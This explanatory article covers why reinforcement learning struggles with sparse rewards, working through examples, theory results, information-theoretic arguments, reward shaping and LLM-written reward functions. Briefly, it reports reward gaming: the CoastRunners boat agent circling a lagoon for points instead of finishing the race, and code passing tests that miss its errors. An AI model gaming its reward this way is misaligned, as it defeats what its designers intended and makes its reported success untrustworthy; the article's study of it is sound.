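# Learning from sparse rewards: why reinforcement learning struggles with them, and what world models and other structure contribute

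## What is a reward signal, and when is it sparse?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the term "reinforcement" to animal psychology, where it means an event that follows a response and makes the response more likely to recur in the same situation. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to play Go and arcade games, navigate stratospheric balloons and design circuits (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). More recently, it has become a central part of the later training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical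 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

A method that learns from scores can't learn without them, and in many tasks they are rare. A game of chess has one result, after dozens of moves, and a proof either passes verification or fails.

### The learning loop

Suppose a robot has to find its charging dock. The route has ten junctions, and at each one the robot can turn left or right. A wrong turn leads to a dead end and ends the attempt. Ten correct turns bring the robot to the dock, where it receives a reward of 1. The reward is 0 everywhere else.

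At each step $t$, the learner observes the state $s_t$ (here, the junction it has reached), takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. It chooses actions using a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. A full attempt is called an episode, though language model researchers usually call it a rollout. The number of decisions in an episode is its horizon, which is at most ten for the robot.

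The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Often a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim of the whole exercise is a policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $T$ is its length, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes the policy might produce. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces a reward of 1 on the thousandth step to about 0.00004 in the return measured from the first step.

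How likely is any one episode? Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the probability as a product:

$$P(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The learner controls only the $\pi$ factors. The environment determines the others, which the learner does not know at first. For the robot, without discounting, $J(\pi)$ is the probability of reaching the dock, which is the product of its probabilities of turning correctly at each of the ten junctions. A robot that flips a coin at every junction has an expected return of $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024.

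Supervised learning, the more common form of machine learning, would solve this problem easily, because its training data pair each example with the right answer, such as turning left at junction four. Ten such examples would be enough. The robot instead gets a reward that, in Barto's words, "only evaluates the action taken", and carries no information about which action would have been best or how to change. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a set of teaching notes, compares reward to a class grade, which goes up when a student does well but can't be used to work out the answer to a test question.

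Another difference is that a reinforcement learner produces its own examples by acting, whereas a supervised learner usually receives them from outside. If the robot's policy never turns left at the first junction, more practice under that policy will produce no data about what lies to the left.

### Sparse, dense and delayed reward

A sparse reward, like the robot's, is zero except in a few states or at the end of a successful episode. A dense reward gives graded feedback at most steps. A designer could make the robot's reward dense by giving 0.1 for every correct turn. The best possible return would still be 1, but a robot that chose turns by coin flip would now receive some reward in half of its episodes, and it could learn the correct turn at the first junction before it ever reached the second.

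A more useful test of sparsity than counting zeros is whether the reward distinguishes better behaviour from worse at the learner's current level. For example, designers of maze tasks often subtract 1 point for every step until the learner escapes, to encourage speed. This reward is never zero inside the maze, but until the first escape it is the same whatever the learner does, so it gives no more guidance than zeros would. In the master's thesis *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Hare (2019) allows for such cases by calling a signal sparse when most of the rewards are not positive.

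A reward can also be delayed, meaning that it arrives well after the actions that caused it. Rewards are often both sparse and delayed, as in chess, but they can be one without the other. A slot machine with a thousand levers, only one of which pays, gives a sparse but immediate reward. The reward is dense but delayed if a controller in a chemical plant gets a quality reading every minute that reflects settings from an hour before.

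### Finding a reward and knowing what earned it

Sparse reward on a long task combines two difficulties, which call for different remedies.

A learner has to divide its attempts between exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known, and exploitation, which means using what already seems to work. A common compromise is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. This works tolerably when a single unusual action reveals something, but badly when it takes ten correct unusual actions in a row to reveal anything.

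Exploration is a problem in its own right, as becomes clear when it is removed. Chen and colleagues distinguish ordinary interaction, in which the learner can only continue from wherever its actions lead, from access to a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. With such a simulator, someone could place the robot at the tenth junction, learn the correct turn in two tries, then do the same at the ninth, and so on back to the start. The reward would be as sparse as before, but it would no longer be hard to find because the robot wouldn't have to travel to it.

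Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a reward. Marvin Minsky, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, raised it in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny environment in which the learner makes a series of choices between two actions, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. A learner that picks at random succeeds half the time, so exploration is easy. But each success also includes later choices that made no difference, and the reward doesn't indicate which choice mattered.

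In the robot's maze, by contrast, finding the dock is hard, but assigning credit is easy once the robot has found it, because every turn on a successful route was necessary. Realistic tasks tend to have both problems. For example, a two-hundred-line program that passes its tests is hard to find, and some of its lines are essential, some are harmless, and a few are probably mistakes that happened not to matter. Pignatelli and colleagues add that as environments grow more complex, each action affects a smaller part of the outcome, which makes it harder to tell good decisions from luck. They also find that the field has no settled mathematical definition of credit. In practice, researchers mostly use estimates of how much return follows an action.

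### How algorithms turn reward into learning

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly, so that actions followed by high return become more likely. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After an episode, for each step $t$, it makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

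Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the policy, for instance the weights of the network, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The last term, the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable, and the return sets how far to move them.

The formula follows from the product for $P(\tau)$ above. The expected return is a sum over episodes of probability times return, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So the gradient of $J$ is the average, over episodes, of the return times $\nabla_\theta \ln P(\tau)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is a quantity that the learner can estimate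 just by acting, with no knowledge of how the environment works. (Using $G_t$ in place of the whole return only leaves out rewards that came before the action, which the action cannot have caused.)

Suppose a single parameter sets the robot's chance of turning left at a junction through the logistic function, and that chance starts at 50%. The robot turns left and later reaches the dock. The gradient term is 0.5, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the parameter rises by 0.05 and the chance of turning left rises to about 51.2%. If the robot had missed the dock, $G_t$ would have been 0 and the parameter would not have changed.

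In the environment where only the first choice matters, REINFORCE weights every action in a successful episode by the same return, including the irrelevant ones. Over many episodes, the updates for the irrelevant choices cancel out and those for the first choice accumulate. The method is therefore correct on average, but individual updates are noisy and learning can be slow.

Value learning takes a less direct route: the learner estimates how much return to expect from each situation, and picks actions by those estimates. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, the learner keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

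$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket compares the old estimate with a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The learner can therefore improve its estimates before the episode ends, provided that the values further along are already informative, which at first they aren't. If all of the robot's estimates start at zero, its first arrival at the dock changes only the estimate for the correct turn at the tenth junction. The next time it passes from the ninth junction to the tenth, the estimate for the turn it took at the ninth rises too, and later passes raise the estimates for earlier junctions in the same way. Barto states that the estimates are sure to become correct if, broadly, the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and its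 step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This condition assumes that the learner has already solved its exploration problem.

Both of these methods are model-free, meaning that they learn a policy or a set of values directly from experience. A model-based method also learns, or is given, a description of how the environment responds to actions, and uses it to plan ahead or practise in simulation. Researchers often call this description a world model when the system learns it for itself. The robot's world model would be a map, and the robot can add a corridor to it even when an attempt fails. Chen and colleagues explain that a learned model can be reused for a new task in the same environment, but takes memory and computation. In each setting they analyse, model-based algorithms also use data as efficiently as possible, even when data are very scarce, while standard versions of Q-learning fall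 short in some of these settings. Whether any model-free method can match this while still using less memory is an open question. These theorems cover environments with a finite number of states and no neural network to generalise between them, so they support using models in principle but don't establish what happens in a large practical system.

### Why anyone would choose a sparse reward

However, dense rewards are harder to design than sparse ones. A sparse reward such as "won the game" or "the tests pass" is short, checkable, and close to what the designer wants. To score each move, the designer has to judge which moves are good, and a designer who could do that reliably would have less need to train anything. Hare points out that designing such rewards requires understanding the best behaviour in advance, and that a designer who lacks this understanding may end up training poor behaviour.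 In the standard example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them but lose the game. Carefully designed intermediate rewards can help (the practice is known as reward shaping), but each one is another chance to reward the wrong thing.

Chen and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer, among the techniques that have proved highly effective at improving reasoning in language models. A sparse reward like this is easier to specify correctly than a dense one, but it can still go wrong. If the reward is for passing tests, incorrect code can earn it when the tests miss the error.

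Designers keep choosing rewards from which the basic algorithms should learn very little, yet some of the resulting systems appear to have learned a great deal from a single reward at the end of a game or a proof. One explanation is that practical successes with sparse reward depend on other structure: regularities in the environment, shaped rewards, demonstrations, search, a world model, or pretraining on other data. This explanation also holds that such dependence narrows the range of high-scoring solutions that training can produce. Because every environment has some regularity, the first claim risks being true by definition. It is worth testing only where someone can identify the structure responsible and show that learning fails, or slows badly, without it.

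## Why do common algorithms stall when reward is rare?

In a task modelled on a combination lock, the learner starts at the first of 20 positions and chooses one of four actions at each. One action moves it to the next position, and the other three send it to a dead end, where it stays until the 20-step episode ends. Only one sequence of 20 actions opens the lock, which earns a reward of 1, and nothing else is rewarded. This task is a longer version of the robot's route to its charging dock, but it is still short compared with most video games.

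A learner that chooses at random needs $4^{20}$ episodes on average to open the lock, or about 1.1 × 10¹². At a thousand episodes a second, that would take 35 years.

If the designer adds a reward for each correct step, and the learner keeps the correct steps it has found, it has to guess only one action at a time. Each position takes four random guesses on average, so the learner needs about 80 guesses to open the lock. These take only about 60 episodes, because after a correct guess the learner can move on to the next position in the same episode.

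A learner can do about as well without the extra reward if it keeps records. R-MAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, keeps a table of where each action led from each state. For an action it hasn't tried, it optimistically enters the highest possible reward. It then plans the best route through the table, which leads to an untried action because of these optimistic entries. If that action leads to the dead end, the learner records this and doesn't need to try it again.

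The lock has 21 states (the 20 positions and the dead end) and four actions, so the table has 84 entries. Filling each one takes at most one episode of 20 steps, so R-MAX fills the whole table within 84 episodes, or 1,680 steps. In general, for tasks without randomness, the bound on steps is the number of states times the number of actions times the horizon.

R-MAX and the random player face the same sparse reward. The random player can observe after every wrong turn that it has landed in the dead end, but it fails because it ignores this information.

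### The worst case for any learner

Record-keeping works on the lock because every wrong action leads to the same recognisable place. Not every task is so convenient, as Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove for deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They count the steps $N$ that an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding the best policy. With $A$ actions and a horizon of $T$, the best possible algorithm, on the task that suits it least, needs

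$$T\left(\left\lceil \tfrac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil - 1\right) \;\le\; N \;\le\; T\left\lceil \tfrac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil$$

An episode takes $T$ steps, so this comes to about $A^T/2$ episodes, or about 550 billion for four actions and 20 steps.

The upper limit comes from a simple algorithm. In a deterministic task, a policy can be a fixed list of actions, so the learner can try a random half of the $A^T$ possible lists and keep the best one.

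For the lower limit, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task whose states form a tree with branches that never rejoin, so every sequence of actions leads to a different state. One of the $A^T$ leaves holds the reward. Every wrong branch looks as new as the right one, so a failed episode rules out a single leaf and gives no information about the others. R-MAX can't help here. With four actions and 20 steps, the tree has about 1.5 trillion states, and the R-MAX bound is about ten times the number of steps needed to try half of the action sequences.

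The number of actions and the horizon therefore don't determine how hard a task is. The lock and the tree have the same actions, horizon and single reward, yet the best learner needs billions of times more episodes for the tree. The difference comes from whether failed episodes give the learner information it can reuse.

### A slope too gentle to climb

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE improve the policy through small changes that raise the expected return, without keeping a table of the environment. On a task like the lock, almost no small change affects that return.

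Let $p_i$ be the probability of the correct action at position $i$. As with the robot, the expected return is the product of these probabilities, so its slope with respect to any one of them is the product of all the others:

$$J = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{20}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_j} = \prod_{i \neq j} p_i$$

The slope is $(1/4)^{19}$, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹², if every probability is 1/4, and about 0.135 if every probability is 0.9. Improving one step noticeably raises the chance of reward only when the learner is already likely to get the other 19 right.

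Suppose the learner adjusts these probabilities directly, knows the slope exactly, and uses a step size of 0.1. Ignoring the small correction that keeps the probabilities at each position adding up to one, raising every probability from 25% to 26% would take about 19 billion updates. Raising them from 26% to near certainty would take about another 19 billion.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a result of this kind for a chain of $H+2$ states. Each state offers four actions, only one of which makes progress towards the far end, and the only reward is for taking that action in the last state. The discount factor is $H/(H+1)$, so that rewards far down the chain still count. As in the calculation above, the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every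 state, and $H$ is large enough, then

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\right\| \le \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4} \quad\text{and}\quad V^{\star}(s_0) - V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0) \ge \frac{H+1}{8} - \frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}$$

Here $V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)$ is the policy's expected discounted return from the start of the chain, and $V^\star(s_0)$ is the highest possible. The first inequality gives an upper bound on the gradient's norm, and the second gives a lower bound on how far the policy's return falls below the optimum.

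How large does $H$ have to be? The proposition covers derivatives up to order $k$, where

$$k \le \frac{H}{40\log(2H)} - 1$$

The gradient is the first derivative, so $k$ must be at least 1. This requires $H$ to be above about 560, so the proposition doesn't apply to something as short as the lock. For $H = 600$, it limits the gradient to about 3 × 10⁻⁷², while the policy's return is at least 75 below the best, and no return can exceed 601. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round that gradient to zero.

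This is the exact gradient, averaged over every episode the policy could produce, so better sampling would not make it any larger. Measuring the curvature of the return as well as its slope doesn't easily solve the problem either, because the same limit applies to the second derivatives from about $H = 900$, and to higher-order derivatives in longer chains. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the standard theorems on escaping flat regions don't guarantee success here.

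A gradient can be small either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it hardly ever visits the states that matter. An algorithm that uses only the gradient can't distinguish these cases, so on the chain it would treat its starting policy as nearly optimal.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, show that the problem extends beyond chains. Under mild conditions, the gradient of any policy that chooses actions partly at random shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser. Unlike the chain result, theirs doesn't link the shrinkage to the length of the task.

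Sometimes the gradient even points away from the reward. In *MADE*, Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) run experiments on a lock with two chains of steps, where each chain ends in a reward but every correct step carries a small penalty. Until the learner reaches the end of a chain, all its experience suggests that the best place to be is the dead end that follows a wrong step.

### Learning from a handful of successes

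In practice, a learner can't average over every possible episode. It plays a batch of $N$ episodes and estimates the gradient from them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \,\nabla_\theta \ln P(\tau_i)$$

$R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. With a pass-or-fail reward it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so only the successes contribute. If there are none, the estimate is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change, however many episodes the learner played. (In language-model training, a set of attempts at one problem with this result is an all-fail group.)

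Many algorithms subtract the average return of the batch from each $R_i$, so that failed episodes score below average and the actions in them become less likely. This makes learning steadier when the batch contains both successes and failures. But when every episode fails, each return equals the average, so the estimate is still zero.

A few successes give the learner some signal, but a very noisy one. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand episodes and trains on batches of 100, about 90% of batches contain no success. A batch with one success makes the success rate look like 1%, ten times too high, and the resulting update is too large by the same factor. These errors average out over many batches, but early updates can damage the policy before that happens. Estimating the success rate to within about 10% of its true value would take roughly 100,000 episodes, compared with 100 for a policy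 that succeeds half the time.

Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, illustrate the effect with a sparse version of Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their policy has only two parameters, so they can map its expected return, and most of the map is flat. They ran a common policy-gradient algorithm for 1,000 iterations from five random starts. The parameters wandered on the flat part, but the algorithm converged when it started in a region with a slope.

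They model the wandering as a random walk. In $d \ge 3$ dimensions, the chance that such a walk ever reaches a sphere of radius $r$ centred a distance $R$ from its start is $(r/R)^{d-2}$. If $r$ is half of $R$, the chance is 1 in 256 with ten parameters and about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ with a hundred. These figures aren't a forecast for neural networks, whose good solutions needn't lie inside one small sphere. The model also assumes constant noise, whereas plain REINFORCE doesn't change the parameters when every return is zero, but the algorithm doesn't guide them towards the reward in either case.

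Value learning also makes no progress until the first success. If all Q-learning estimates start at zero and the learner breaks ties at random, it acts randomly until it first opens the lock, after about 1.1 × 10¹² episodes. The estimates then improve one position at a time from the end backwards, as in the robot's maze, which takes about a third more episodes. Storing and replaying the successful episode avoids most of these extra episodes, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first success.

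The usual compromise between exploring and exploiting can make the wait much longer. Suppose the learner always breaks ties in favour of the same default action, and picks a random action 10% of the time. The learner then has a 2.5% chance of choosing correctly at any position where the default is wrong. If the default is wrong at all 20 positions, the learner will need about 10³² episodes to open the lock.

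### How much information is in a pass or a fail?

There is another way to see why so many episodes are necessary, which is to measure how much a result can reveal. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the chance of success is $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

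bits, a quantity known as the binary entropy. (This $H$ has nothing to do with the length of the chain.) It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a success rate of 50%. When the learner nearly always fails, another failure is no surprise and reveals very little.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Chance of no success in 100 episodes | Episodes to estimate the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
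| 50% | 1 | negligible | 100 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.003% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 37% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 90% | 99,900 |

The lock has $4^{20}$ possible combinations, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2 4^{20} = 40$ bits. Under random play, one episode's reward carries about 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. Dividing 40 bits by this amount gives about a trillion episodes, in line with the direct count. If every correct step is rewarded, a random guess at the next action has a 1/4 chance of being right. The result of each guess then carries 0.81 bits, so a few dozen guesses are enough.

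A task that the learner solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time, because binary entropy is symmetrical. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method for language models on this idea. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. If it mostly fails, it tries again from partway through one of its successful attempts, and if it mostly succeeds, it tries again from partway through one of its failures. Both changes push the success rate towards 50%.

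On a set of mathematics problems, ordinary training of a small model took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Helping the model with only the hard problems reduced this to 186 steps, and also making the easy ones harder reduced it to 110. The entropy argument would predict the large gain from making easy problems harder, which is difficult to explain by a shortage of successes alone. The comparison doesn't include repeated training runs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

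Entropy measures the most information a learner could get from the reward, but an algorithm may use much less. Zhu and colleagues point out that the size of the update also depends on the contents of the attempts, which the success rate doesn't capture.

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text and gets a correction for every one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning, the model may instead write hundreds of thousands of tokens and then get a single number, often just a pass or a fail. Writing those tokens also takes more computation than reading the same amount of text, because the model has to produce them one after another.

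Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides no more than 16 bits of information per token early on, falling to a few bits once the model can predict most of what comes next. At three bits per token, a 100,000-token text would provide up to 300,000 bits, compared with at most one bit from a pass-or-fail mark on an attempt of the same length. But the bits aren't equally useful. Many of those in pretraining concern arbitrary choices of wording, whereas the one bit from the reward is about whether the model did the task.

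### What better learners can do

The entropy limit applies only to the reward. An episode also shows the learner which states its actions led to, and on the lock these observations are far more useful than the reward. R-MAX uses them, but REINFORCE does not. It multiplies the update for each action by the return, so it learns nothing from an episode whose return is zero.

For the same reason, the vanishing gradient doesn't make the chain a hard task. Agarwal and colleagues' lower bound applies to methods that search for a policy by following the gradient. They state that it is not information-theoretic, meaning that it doesn't limit every possible algorithm. R-MAX and E3, an earlier algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, solve the chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. If the chain with $H = 600$ ran in episodes of 602 steps, the R-MAX bound would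 be about 1.45 million steps.

Even gradient methods can avoid stalling if training starts from a wider range of states. The theorems of Agarwal and colleagues depend on the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there. On the chain, every episode starts at the same end, so the ratio is infinite. If training started equally often from each of the 602 states, the ratio would be at most 602, and gradient ascent on the action probabilities would be guaranteed to get close to the best return in a polynomial number of updates. The robot that someone places at the tenth junction is in this situation. The guarantee is very loose, though. For $H = 600$ and an error of 1, the bound is around 10²⁷ updates.

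A variant called the natural policy gradient avoids the mismatch if it has exact gradients. With the common softmax policy, the ordinary gradient for a state scales with how often the policy visits that state. The natural gradient removes this scaling, so the policy improves as fast in rarely visited states as in common ones. Agarwal and colleagues show that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, which is about 720,000 for the chain with $H = 600$ and $\epsilon = 1$. But a learner that works from samples still has an exploration problem, because it has to estimate how good each action is in states it has hardly ever reached, and rescaling doesn't provide the observations it needs to do so.

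### Why the better learners are hard to use

Record-keeping solves the lock in 84 episodes, but people still use random exploration because R-MAX and E3 need to recognise a state when they see it again. The lock has 21 states, and the learner returns to them constantly. A robot that sees through a camera never gets the same image twice, because the light changes, the camera shakes and every pixel carries some noise. If it treated each image as a state, every state in its table would be new and every action untried, so it could spend all its time at one junction recording new images of the same wall.

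One remedy is to group similar states and count visits to each group, but this requires a person or a network to define similarity. If the groups are too broad, the same corridor with its door open and with it closed will share a count, and the learner will miss a difference that matters. The counts become useless again if the groups are so narrow that the learner never visits the same one twice.

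Researchers haven't found a reliable general solution. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2021 that exploration based on visit counts is close to the best possible in small tasks, but that it was unclear how to do it efficiently with neural networks. In 2026, Cho and Tran wrote that it still fails to scale to continuous states with many dimensions, because a model that estimates how familiar a state is becomes inefficient to train and its estimates become noisy. Most practical systems therefore still explore randomly, even though algorithms that do far better on small tasks have existed for more than twenty years.

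Text poses a more basic difficulty than noise. When a language model answers a question, its state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so different routes from the same question never meet. The possible answers form the tree from the worst-case proof, but with perhaps 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step instead of four actions. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

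Learning can still succeed for two reasons. Many different texts can be correct answers, whereas the tree in the proof has one rewarded leaf. A neural network can also apply what it learns from one text to similar texts, which the proof rules out by making every branch unrelated to the rest. A formula that contains only the number of actions and the horizon leaves out both factors. Laidlaw and colleagues found that such worst-case bounds poorly predict which benchmark tasks common algorithms can solve. They proposed replacing the full horizon with an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps a learner has to look ahead before it can identify the best action from the results of random play.

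## How do reward shaping, demonstrations and exploration bonuses help?

When the reward is too rare to learn from, a designer can give the learner other information. Reward shaping adds rewards for reaching states the designer judges promising, and demonstrations show a way to reach the original reward. Exploration bonuses reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar states. Hindsight relabelling turns failed attempts into examples of successfully reaching a different goal.

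### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers usually want extra rewards to speed up learning without changing what the learner ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that are certain to meet this condition. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, known as its potential, which estimates how promising it is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

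$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The learner gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the learner arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. If the designer gives terminal states a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The learner's actions don't affect where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to zero if the potential is bounded.

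Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential for the robot looking for its charging dock rises by 0.1 per junction, from 0 at the first to 0.9 at the tenth. The dock and the dead ends have a potential of 0. Each of the first nine correct turns earns an extra 0.1, and the turn into the dock earns the reward of 1 minus the 0.9 drop in potential. The return is 1, the same as without shaping. A robot that takes a wrong turn at the tenth junction also loses its 0.9 and ends with 0. If the dead end had the same potential as the junction before it, that robot would keep the 0.9, nearly as much as it could earn by reaching the dock.

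Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the learner prefer a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't safely make such a change.

A person can define the potential, for example as the distance to a target, or a trained model can supply it. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a learned estimate of progress as the potential for robots that handle objects. A bad estimate can't change which policy is best, but it can steer the learner toward poor actions for a long time.

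### Why the same best policy doesn't mean the same learning

How much shaping helps depends on the algorithm. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, starts with all its estimates at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. On average, it first reaches the dock after 1,024 episodes without shaping, and after between six and seven with the potential above. A correct turn immediately gets a positive estimate, and a wrong turn after the first junction gets a negative one, so the robot doesn't repeat it. Eric Wiewiora showed that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting the estimates at the potential instead of at zero, which *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes as a "thoughtful initialization".

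The same shaping hardly helps plain REINFORCE. It lowers the return from step $t$ onwards by exactly $\Phi(s_t)$, whichever action the learner takes. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state doesn't change the average update, so a vanishing gradient stays just as small. Many practical policy-gradient systems also learn value estimates and update from them before an episode ends, and these can benefit from shaping.

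A bonus of 0.1 for every correct turn, never subtracted later, does help REINFORCE, because failed episodes in which the robot got further now have higher returns. The bonus is safe in this maze because the robot can't make the same turn twice in an episode. In another environment, the designer would have to check that the agent can't collect the same bonus repeatedly.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyzes the effect of adding a constant $c$ to the potential of every non-terminal state. Each ordinary step then earns $c(1-\gamma)$ less, and the step that ends the episode earns $c$ less. With $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, these reductions are 0.1 and 10. The best policy does not change, but a learner that has not yet received the goal's reward may first learn that ending the episode brings a large penalty.

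Potentials that are never positive, such as minus the distance to the goal, have the opposite effect. In the navigation task that *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyses, the potential starts at −1 and ends at zero whether the learner reaches the goal or dies. The discounted shaping rewards therefore add up to 1 in both cases, and only the task reward distinguishes them. The step that kills the learner can even earn a positive shaping reward, because it raises the potential from a negative value to zero.

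Time limits also weaken the guarantee, because an episode that runs out of time can end in a state with nonzero potential, which leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ in the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, this term would be about 4% of the last state's potential at the task's limit of 324 steps.

### A bonus worth repeating

In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and get nothing extra for finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The game's score, without any added shaping bonus, provided intermediate rewards that the researchers had assumed would lead to winning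 the race.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that keeps going round such a loop and collects a bonus of 0.1 every six steps earns a discounted total of about 1.7, which is more than a reward of 1 for finishing.

Potential-based shaping removes this incentive because the discounted total of the shaping rewards comes to the same boundary term for every policy. Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that every loop is worth zero. In the navigation task, a six-step loop can earn up to about 0.06. But a learner that started at a potential of −1 and went round forever would collect a total shaping reward of 1, the same as if it had gone straight to the goal.

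Several researchers have tried to extend this protection to arbitrary bonuses. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion in 2015 that was meant to turn any bonus into a potential-based one. In 2022, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion could change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the bonus to zero during training instead, so that by the end the learner is trained only on the original reward.

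### Rewards written by language models

Writing a shaping reward takes knowledge of the task, which a language model may have. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to write reward functions in Python for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. They trained a policy on each function with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The model either wrote the function once or could revise it up to three times after short training runs, using the results and automatic warnings about likely mistakes.

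| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

These are success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Shaping helped a lot on DoorKey-8×8, where the learner has to fetch a key, open a door and then reach a goal. It hurt performance on FourRooms, a navigation task with no such sequence of subgoals. No method solved BlockedUnlockPickup.

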